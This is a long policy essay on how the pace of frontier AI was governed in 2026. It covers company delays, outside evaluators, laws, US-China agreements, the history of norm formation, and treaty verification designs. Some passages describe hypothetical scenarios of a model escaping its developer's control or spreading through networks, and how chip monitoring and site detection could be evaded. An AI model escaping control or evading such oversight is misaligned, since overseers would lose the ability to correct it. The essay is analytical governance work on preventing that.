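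The evaluators are the most important part of Amodei's plan, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Six days after his essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first evaluator. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly until pooled or government money was available (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on what the evaluations find.

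METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is more independent. It takes no money from AI companies, although critics including former White House adviser David Sacks question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined cuts to METR's reports but cannot veto its findings. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what the passage said.

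Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control. Anthropic and METR reached a compromise in about five weeks, much faster than states usually do. Their task was easier because Anthropic didn't have to fear that METR would attack it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

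METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down, but it may have pleased potential investors.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期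 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January, and that it was moving over 100 more technical staff into safety and related work.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, while human researchers can study it, before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. He would also let regulators block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He considers it infeasible and undesirable to halt AI development completely, partly because an authoritarian state might then develop advanced AI first. But he doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody.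 He calls Anthropic's own measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei describes a six-week delay as substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half that lead. Anthropic would lose much less if its rivals also slowed down.

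The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that a delay took place. Outsiders' best reason to believe in this voluntary restraint is therefore that securities law is enforced.

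Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay. Index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve. It also wants proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each new capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman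 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity would be an incomplete measure of capability, because later training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures, which it considers commercially sensitive, so that others can follow its progress. Publishing them is a small sacrifice, and rivals could do the same without any change in the law.

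### Accords and laws

On 29 September, only 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to keep technical controls on their models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord names no common evaluator or standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

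The accord is voluntary, but some governments have passed laws with penalties:

| Measure | What companies have to do | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Keep the controls described above | An evaluator that works with the company | Damage to reputation |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
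| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union's AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |

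The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about one eighty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised from investors in November. The European fine could hurt, since a company with annual sales of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

SB 53 works mostly by holding companies to promises they write themselves. A company can weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore resembles the scheme from evolutionary game theory that punishes only broken promises. Companies may respond by promising less. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more ambitious policy separate.

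These laws show what countries in a multipolar world can do within their own borders, but they would not affect a dangerous project in a country that has no such law.

### The United States and China

No court can fine the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, for breaking safety rules, so they have to rely on agreements. In September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington and Moscow installed a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it helped. Such a channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

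The two governments met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the reported outcome covered AI and human involvement in military decisions. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves laboratories free to develop it. It is also hard to verify, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still formally involved.

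Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued further controls on chips. Amodei wants strong controls alongside a slowdown, so that China does not overtake the United States while American companies take more care. A larger lead makes caution less risky for the United States, but it also makes a joint slowdown less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay behind. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

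Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he believes that, he is in the same position as the government in the earlier examples that gains most by going ahead alone. In that case, better information about China's intentions wouldn't change his mind, but evidence that the winner might lose control of its own AI could.

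### Planning for an accident

The frameworks and laws deal mainly with preventing accidents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, published in March 2026, argues that companies and governments have neglected what they would do together if prevention failed. In a crisis they would be discussing the response for the first time, or acting without knowing what the others planned. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work like this:

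1. An independent panel with changing members writes scenarios. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
2. AI laboratories, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies each file a plan. It says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
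3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a laboratory might be relying on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model, while the provider is waiting for a government order.
4. Regular drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios and plans.

Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They could also put up money that they would forfeit if their own trigger occurred and they did nothing.

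The paper accepts that nobody can make the participants keep their word, but argues that the arrangement should be compared with having none at all. Even a few willing participants would face less uncertainty about one another, and a first version would need only some scenarios, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Its example is the International Health Regulations, under which countries must report dangerous outbreaks. Many countries were slow to build the capacity they had promised, which the paper takes as a reason to start early. Covid suggests that starting early may not be enough, because the rules had been in force for over a decade when it arrived and governments still responded in very different ways.

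This reply is convincing for accidents that everybody wants to stop. If a runaway model is spreading through the world's networks, its developer, the cloud providers and rival governments all gain by shutting it down, and knowing one another's plans helps them do it. The reply is much less convincing for the decision to start a risky training run, because a company may know exactly what its rivals would do and still gain by going ahead. Somebody must also have the power to keep the forfeited money. A national authority could keep a company's money, but no authority has that power over both the United States and China.

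### Norms or cheap restraint

The events of 2026 are consistent with norms forming quickly after a warning. Within about five months of the worst break-in, both leading companies had paused some training and agreed to let outsiders in, and one had delayed its next model. OpenAI says its September pause was costly. No authority planned this. Companies copied one another, much as Elinor Ostrom's theory predicts. Amodei partly explains how this happens. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies often became more interested in the practice.

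The same events also fit a less hopeful account, in which companies hold back only while they lose little by it. In February, before the warnings became so public, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and its later delay didn't interrupt its product releases. OpenAI's pause followed accidents that had alarmed customers and politicians, so continuing might have hurt it more than pausing did. Neither government gave up anything it thought it needed to win.

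A delay of six weeks does little to separate the two accounts. Suppose an observer starts out thinking them equally likely. If such a delay had a 90 percent chance of happening when norms were forming and a 70 percent chance when restraint was merely cheap, seeing it should raise the observer's confidence in the first account from 50 to only 56 percent. Now suppose a company extended a delay after a rival had overtaken it, and that this had a 40 percent chance under the first account and a 5 percent chance under the second. Seeing that should raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 89 percent. The probabilities are invented, but they show why the most useful evidence will come from moments when restraint is expensive:

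- In January Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. Waiting longer would be more impressive if a competitor had just released a better model.
- An evaluator may find that a company has broken a promise. If the company lets the evaluator publish the finding and then changes its plans, the inspections have some force. If it finds a new evaluator, they don't.
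- A laboratory that is behind may pause when its own tests go badly. Leaders have more room to be careful, so a follower's pause would say more about the strength of the norm.
- One government may use the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident before the other could have discovered it.

Support for new laws is harder to interpret. A company that fears an accident would want rules that bind everyone, but so would a market leader that wanted to keep newcomers out. Stronger evidence that a company fears an accident would be its support for a rule that would restrict it more than its rivals, such as a longer waiting period for whoever has the most capable model.

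## Whether norms can form fast enough

If the pauses of 2026 were the start of a norm, that norm might still take years to grow strong enough to restrain a company or government that stood to lose by following it. AI will keep improving in the meantime, so how long a norm takes to gain that strength matters as much as whether it forms.

### How norms spread between states

No world legislature made the rule that armies should spare medics. A Swiss banker, Henry Dunant, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and campaigned until European governments accepted the rule in the first Geneva Convention of 1864. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use cases like this to divide the life of a norm into three stages:

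1. *Emergence.* Campaigners such as Dunant persuade a few governments.
2. *Cascade.* Once enough governments accept the norm, others copy them, often without any pressure at home. Their leaders want other countries and their own citizens to think well of them.
3. *Internalisation.* People take the norm for granted. Few now discuss whether women should vote.

A norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have accepted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, roughly a third of those that existed, and another 48 adopted it in the next twenty years. The ban on landmines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 signed the treaty that December.

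The landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, and it could still do good because every country that stops laying mines spares some people. But if 120 governments renounced superintelligence while the United States and China kept pursuing it, the effect would be small. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. For AI, the critical states are the ones that would have to give up the most.

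They also report that norms spread more easily when they are clear and protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of the injured, but there are no such images of a future loss of control over AI, and researchers disagree about how it would happen. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's work on AI governance, describes the lack of red lines as the main gap, especially for AI that people could not control or contain.

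The three stages are more useful for describing norms that succeeded than for predicting which ones will. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach a tipping point and that nobody has explained when to expect one.

### The nuclear taboo

The taboo on using nuclear weapons first is the most encouraging precedent, because it developed against the wishes of the strongest state. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces its history. Shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and most American leaders saw the attack as a continuation of the bombing that had already destroyed other cities.

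President Truman began to set the bomb apart by giving custody of it to a civilian commission in 1946. Two years later a United Nations commission placed it in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, alongside poison gas and germ weapons. Hydrogen bomb tests then spread radioactive fallout around the world, and from 1954 a protest movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan.

The Eisenhower administration resisted the taboo against using nuclear weapons. It introduced small nuclear weapons throughout the armed forces, and in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they had to "remove the taboo". By 1957 he conceded that world opinion would not accept the use of such weapons in local wars. The taboo had largely prevailed by the early 1960s, about 15 years after Hiroshima.

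Sceptics would call this prudence, since by then each superpower could destroy the other. Tannenwald replies that the taboo began to form before that stalemate and that it restrained American leaders even when they had no retaliation to fear. Besides protest, she credits the Soviet Union's interest in discrediting a weapon in which the United States led, and the passing years without nuclear war, each of which made the next use harder to justify. In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she also granted that luck had played a part.

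The taboo against using nuclear weapons is good evidence that citizens and weaker states can help create a norm that a dominant power resists. But it forbids only their use, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads while it took hold. A similar norm for AI, which let companies build superintelligence if they promised not to misuse it, would not prevent an accident during training.

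### Experiments on tipping points

Experimenters can vary the size of a campaign, which historians can't do with the protests of the 1950s. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each player typed a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different one.

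In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A minority can change a norm because people judge from small samples. Centola and colleagues model players who remember about their last 12 meetings and choose the name that would have served them best. If a quarter of the people a player meets use the new name, the player has a 1.4 percent chance of having heard it in at least seven of those meetings, enough to make them switch. At 15 percent, the chance is only 0.07 percent. Each convert makes the next switch more likely, so a modest difference in the size of the minority can determine whether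 the new name takes over.

Large language models can settle on conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with 24 agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters, remembered its last five meetings, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions didn't mention the larger group. With three of the four models tested, the population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

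The agents chose some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had started with no preference. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent with one model and letter to 67 percent with another. AI agents might therefore agree on a rule very quickly, but the rule could be arbitrary or planted by a few hostile agents.

Both experiments tested coordination, which is easier than restraint. Nobody in the naming game gains by using a different name from everyone else, while a company that races when others pause may gain a great deal. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal threshold, and a game in which players can gain by cheating could have a higher threshold or none. The results apply best to the intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

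*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) goes further and argues that language-model agents can't show how norms of cooperation arise, because they have nothing at stake. Agents may also cooperate without having a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, ran a public goods game with 12 agents and asked each one privately what the others usually gave and what they ought to give. Having to answer raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. By the end, the agents agreed more closely about what others usually gave than about what they ought to give.

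The same questions would help to interpret the behaviour of AI companies. Two companies that pause in the same month may share a belief that pausing is right, or each may simply have found it convenient. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the justifications people give for not following it. The United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would have had little reason to do if no norm existed. Similarly, a company that felt obliged to justify *not* pausing would be better evidence of a norm than one that paused when it was convenient.

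### How long past rules took

*The Tragedy of Productivity* contrasts AI's short timeline with the decades before arms control, giving 1925 to 1993 for chemical weapons and 1942 to 1968 for nuclear ones. The chemical dates exaggerate the wait. In 1925 governments had just banned the use of poison gas, ten years after the first large gas attack, and 1993 is the year they agreed to give up the weapons altogether. A partial rule can arrive much sooner than a complete one, so this table separates them:

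| Danger | When people recognised it | First restraint | More formal rule | Years to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from nuclear tests | 1953–54 | Moratorium by three powers, 1958 | Ban on tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | 4–5 and 9–10 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1946 | International inspection agency, 1957 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 11 and 22 |
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974 | American ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4 and 13 |
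| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | 1973 | Voluntary moratorium, 1974 | Conditions on American research grants, 1976 | 1 and 3 |
| Nuclear weapons in Latin America | 1962 | Declaration by five presidents, 1963 | Regional treaty, 1967 | 1 and 5 |
| Lasers designed to blind soldiers | 1986 | None | Ban by treaty, 1995 | 9 |

The starting dates are matters of judgement, and some of the treaties took another two or three years to come into force. The table also leaves out every danger that never got a rule, so the typical wait is longer than the table shows. Some restraints didn't last, such as the test moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 by resuming tests.

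Formal rules came fastest for recombinant DNA. The scientists involved were few and mostly knew one another. They depended heavily on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could make safety rules a condition of funding. They also had little to lose by waiting. AI companies are few too, but they raise their own money and could lose a market by waiting.

Governments agreed on the last two rules in the table before the danger had fully arrived. No Latin American country had a nuclear weapon in 1967, and no army had made blinding lasers standard equipment by 1995. A weapon is easier to renounce when nobody relies on it yet. But in 1899 several governments, including Germany's, had also agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. An early rule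 can fail if its wording is narrow or if the weapon turns out to be more useful than expected.

### How fast AI is moving

There are several ways to measure the pace of AI, and they give different answers:

- *Length of tasks.* METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if AI can complete it half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its recent values downwards by up to 20 percent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.
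- *Cyber capability.* The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found newer models ahead of the trend. It also gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's general measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time.
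- *Lag of open-weight models.* Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag behind the best models at about three months in late 2025. The institute's 2025 report put it at four to eight. The lag can be much longer for a particular skill, as Kimi K3's low hacking score suggests.
- *Time between safety thresholds.* OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026 and named its first "Critical" one in September, about seven months later. This is a single interval at one company, which had applied the "High" label as a precaution.

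Suppose a norm takes three years to form, as the rules for recombinant DNA did, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Task length would then double nine times while the norm formed, a 512-fold increase. If AI started with tasks that take a person 16 hours, it would end with tasks that take 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubled every eight months, it would grow about 23-fold, and if it doubled every 89 days, about 5,000-fold. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last three years.

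Danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a system can do. If it had done so over nine doublings of task length, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would have become 51 percent. But if escaping from its developer takes 150 hours of skilled work, the danger from a system may be close to zero until it can do that much, and serious soon after. Danger also depends on who can use the system and how good the safeguards are. Defenders can use the same progress to find and repair flaws.

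Gan assumes that research capacity takes twice as long to double as computing power, because returns diminish. In his model, three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month run of rapid progress, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but if danger does come that late, a norm that arrived only slightly late could miss most of what it was meant to prevent.

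### Whether a central authority would be faster

Most of the norms in this history grew out of harm that people survived. The anti-nuclear movement drew its evidence from Hiroshima and fallout, and hardly anyone would have joined it before 1945. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that learning by doing may not be feasible for AI, because failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. If nobody survived the first serious loss of control, no norms could grow out of it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that norms alone can manage the danger of losing control of AI.

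A central authority wouldn't necessarily do better. A world body has to be negotiated too, and such negotiations have usually taken longer than the informal restraint before them took to form. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most thought strong global treaties or governing bodies by 2030 were highly desirable but much less probable. They also thought governments were unlikely to restrict larger models much for safety reasons.

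An authority that already exists can act quickly. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. None of the five countries with a veto objected. The United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council could not act as fast against an AI project that either of them wanted to protect.

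A central authority therefore has an advantage in speed only if it exists before the emergency. Building one would take years, during which the world would still depend on norms, national laws and whatever agreements the leading powers could reach.

### What could change the race

*Warning incidents* can help norms form faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban for years, and they signed one less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI version, in which countries together shut down an escaped system, recognise the escape as a warning and limit the size of new training runs. The break-ins of 2026 had a similar but milder effect on companies. But a warning helps only if it comes early enough and people agree on what it means. A government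 could also see the same incident as proof of how powerful AI has become, and speed up its development.

Rules agreed in advance would let people act on a warning without first negotiating a response. A rule that takes effect when a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities could also keep up with progress better than one tied to a fixed training cost. Rehm's votes on expulsion suggest that the best time to agree on such a rule may be while it is unclear whose model will pass the test first. Companies could still dispute whether a model had passed.

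AI might help negotiators compare drafts or inspectors search satellite images and computer logs. This would save the most time where paperwork and analysis cause the delay, and much less where a government doesn't want to sign. Each side would also need to trust that the other's AI had not shaped the advice it received. The 2 percent minorities in Ashery and colleagues' experiment are a reason for caution about letting AI agents settle the terms among themselves.

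*Delay* gives a norm more time to form, but a short delay helps little. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay holds back about a third of a doubling. To limit growth over three years to eightfold, developers would have to pause for two of those years. Delay by one country can even do harm. In Gan's model, some rules that make the leading country safer increase the risk to the world, because a rival that keeps racing can catch up when AI is already very capable.

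A joint delay avoids that problem but is harder to maintain between equals. If Gan's follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up with a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

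## Designs for enforcing limits without a world government

Gan's model treats monitoring as a cost. Several groups have worked out what monitoring would involve in practice and who would respond to a breach. Their designs don't require a world government, but most need the strongest states to take part.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

One of the most detailed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using today's AI. The main terms are:

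- *Members.* The United States and China would lead, as the first members of an executive council. They would bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI, or by sanctions if necessary.
- *Limits.* Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and runs above 10^22 would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent outside a monitored building. Governments would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms.
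- *Detection.* Inspectors would watch the chips, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check for themselves.
- *Punishment.* Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt an offender's project by other means.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. The cap on chips supports the cap on training. If an H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10^24 operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its own numbers as guesses that need further study.

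Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They think the two powers together could stop any third country. But if the United States joined an agreement and then left, the remaining members would have no good remedy. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI alone has more AI hardware than all of China. Sanctions might slow the United States, but "disrupting" its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

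MIRI hopes that no government would want to leave the treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owner too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies. But a government that trusted its engineers to control a superintelligence would still be tempted to leave, so the treaty depends on neither the US nor the Chinese government having that trust.

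The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the strongest state act first. The United States would require every company that is based there, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs above 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It would press other countries to do the same, and could lift its own pause if they refused. The main penalty would therefore be an American return to racing, which would not protect other countries if the United States cheated.

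### How inspectors would watch the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching known ones and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what. They think the United States could introduce all of these checks in about a year. They designed the checks for export controls but suggest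 that a treaty could also use them.

Inside a monitored data centre, inspectors would combine several methods:

1. They count the chips, and sealed cameras show whether anybody moves them.
2. Meters record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions usually needs much less.
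3. The owner keeps a record of what the chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample and see whether they get the same results.
4. If doubts remain, they switch off the power to the building.

Staff are another source of information. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, few enough to interview. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would make banned research harder to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares carrying out an unapproved training run under such inspection to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing.

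### Where verification weakens

That comparison holds only for runways the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites will be the first task to fail. The table combines their account of what outsiders can see with training times calculated from the H100 speed given above.

| Size of site, in H100s or equivalent | What outsiders can see | Time to reach MIRI's limit (10^24) | Time to reach Aguirre's limit (10^27) |
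|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, which buildings of this size rarely have | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | Over 600 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing Aguirre's limit. They would help little with MIRI's, because a site that looks like a supermarket could break that limit in under a month. MIRI's treaty would depend mainly on knowing where the chips are.

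*Existing chips* make that difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work would probably trace most of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could remain unaccounted for. That is 5 percent of the total, enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Most of them probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but an inspector would still have to rule out the exceptions. A state that deliberately concealed a site might hide 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, 100,000.

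*More efficient algorithms* shrink the site that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today. At that rate, it would take only 10,000 in just over two years, and satellites would begin to miss the sites. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, that drop would take almost six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary improvement.

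Checking compliance with a research ban is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips can't rule out progress in secret data centres. AI models can now do some of the research themselves, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspectors could use software to examine everything people ask AI systems to do, but they would have to cover nearly every relevant group of chips in the world. They would also see much of people's private lives and business, so this part of the design comes closest to the surveillance that opponents of central authority fear.

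How well these designs work depends partly on when governments agree to them. *AI breakout time* argues that current models speed up the development of their successors, so the more capable models are when a pause begins, the less time a cheat would need to reach dangerous capabilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that limits on training come too late if somebody has already trained a dangerous system. Governments would then have to control who runs the system, and running it may take only a few machines.

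### A pause built into the chips

Fithian, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues proposed another approach in a working paper in October 2026. They call it a *hardwired pause*, and it would last about ten years:

1. The United States and China agree to stop training new frontier models, provided that each can check on the other. Other states join if possible.
2. Factories stop making chips that can train such models. They make *inference-only chips* instead, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Some would have one approved model built into their circuits.
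3. Governments find and register the great majority of existing chips, and inspectors watch them until the new ones replace them.
4. Scientists who need the old kind of chip use it openly, in research centres under international supervision.

Cheating would be worthwhile only on a very large scale. Fithian says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. Someone who wanted to go well beyond it would have to divert that many chips while pretending to use them to serve customers. Businesses also tend to declare expensive equipment because they can deduct the cost from their taxes.

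These designs are weakest in the years before suitable chips replace existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that suitable chips were one to four years away, and warned that owners could easily use some existing inference chips for training. Until the new chips arrive, inspectors have to prove that the old ones aren't training anything. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what would count as proof, such as accounting for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation or wiping its memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met the standard. Fithian agrees that the tools are still in development but thinks some of their faults matter less because cheating would have to happen on a large scale.

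Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop existing models from helping to invent better training methods. By the time the pause ended, or a country broke it, that country might need fewer chips for training than before.

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen rely on the logic of repeated games, rather than a new police force, to enforce an agreement. The penalty for a breach is the collapse of the agreement, but they admit that leaders may lack the patience for this to work. The countries that supply chipmaking equipment could also cut off an offender.

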